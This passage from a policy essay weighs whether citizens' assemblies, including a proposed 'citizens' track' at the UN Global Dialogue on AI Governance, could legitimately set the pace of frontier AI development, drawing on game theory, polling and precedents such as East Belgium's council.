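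Whether the game is a stag hunt matters even more. If racing alone is worth 5 and slowing down together is worth 4, each side will want to race once it is sure the other won't, so assurance makes things worse. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead is worth less than shared safety because it might end in disaster for everyone, including the leader. That depends on how likely disaster is. If a lone racer gets 5 without a disaster and 0 with one, slowing down together is better only if the chance of disaster is above 20%.

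Governments may well put the chance lower. Hendrix (2026) quotes President Trump in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* rejecting a slowdown in September because "whoever wins AI, wins". Someone who believes that would oppose a slowdown even with assurances about China. The heads of the leading companies have been more receptive, but Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed Amodei's call for pacing without helping to work out the details.

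A global assembly also couldn't compel a state to act, and might not be as neutral as its supporters hope. If it mirrored the world's population, about 17 of every 100 members would come from China and four from the United States. American officials would probably object to that imbalance, and Chinese members might not feel free to criticise their own government. The organisers could make the assembly more credible to Washington and Beijing by giving both countries equal numbers, but it would then be less representative of the world.

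Elected politicians also object that voters can't remove people chosen by lot. This caused little trouble in East Belgium, where parliament created the council unanimously and kept the final decision. A global assembly could likewise recommend a pace and report on compliance, while national legislatures decided whether to adopt the recommendation. It might also help legislatures find out what voters want. In five US polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of adults said AI is moving too fast or should slow down. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 63% supported pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. But the pollsters' questions varied, and few respondents will have thought about the downsides of a pause. An assembly could show whether majority support remains after people discuss them.

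In another essay, Landemore wrote that a worldwide series of in-person assemblies, ending in a global one, would be right if a few years were available, but that they may not be. A smaller assembly could start sooner inside a single company. Democracy Without Borders describes an earlier proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to replace or supplement OpenAI's appointed board members with a global citizens' assembly. Unlike a witness, its members would have a board's formal authority over one developer, but they would have no influence over the others.

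### A citizens' track at the United Nations

A campaign for a "citizens' track" is trying to add public deliberation to existing talks. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. MLex's *AI rules need public input to avoid legitimacy crisis* (2026) reported that the campaign launched alongside it. Connected by Data is the campaign's temporary secretariat, and the campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, lists the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly among its supporters.

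*Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) proposes that local assemblies around the world discuss questions chosen by the Dialogue and report to its next meeting. "Docking points", such as places on the agenda, would ensure that delegates heard them. Affected communities would help review whether governments and companies had kept their commitments, and someone would track how public input had changed the discussion. The proposal is modelled on an assembly of 100 people from around the world that deliberated for more than 40 hours before COP30, the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil.

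These requests would provide a named recipient and something close to a review date, both of which the French convention lacked, but they would not provide power. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the Dialogue produces no binding agreements. Its chairs write a summary, which carries less political weight because governments don't negotiate it. Even if a citizens' assembly persuaded every delegate, no company would be obliged to change its research.

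The timetable is slow too. The next Dialogue is on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. At its current rate, METR's measure would grow nearly sevenfold between the two meetings. The track is therefore better suited to setting lasting principles, such as who should have access to evidence, than to deciding when to slow down.

Davies and Colom (2025), in *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, suggest that companies could help pay for public input but warn that those companies might co-opt it. Governments or foundations without a stake in the companies should pay for public input on automated AI research, for the same reason that a developer should not sponsor a panel.

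National bodies can give deliberation more effect in the meantime. Davies describes a consultation on AI in schools that the UK's Department for Education commissioned in 2025. More than 1,000 students took part over six weeks, and the department changed its standards for generative AI as a result. It could do so because it had asked the question and already controlled the standards. A legislature that commissioned a panel on automated AI research would be in a similar position if it first gave a regulator the authority to act on the panel's answer.
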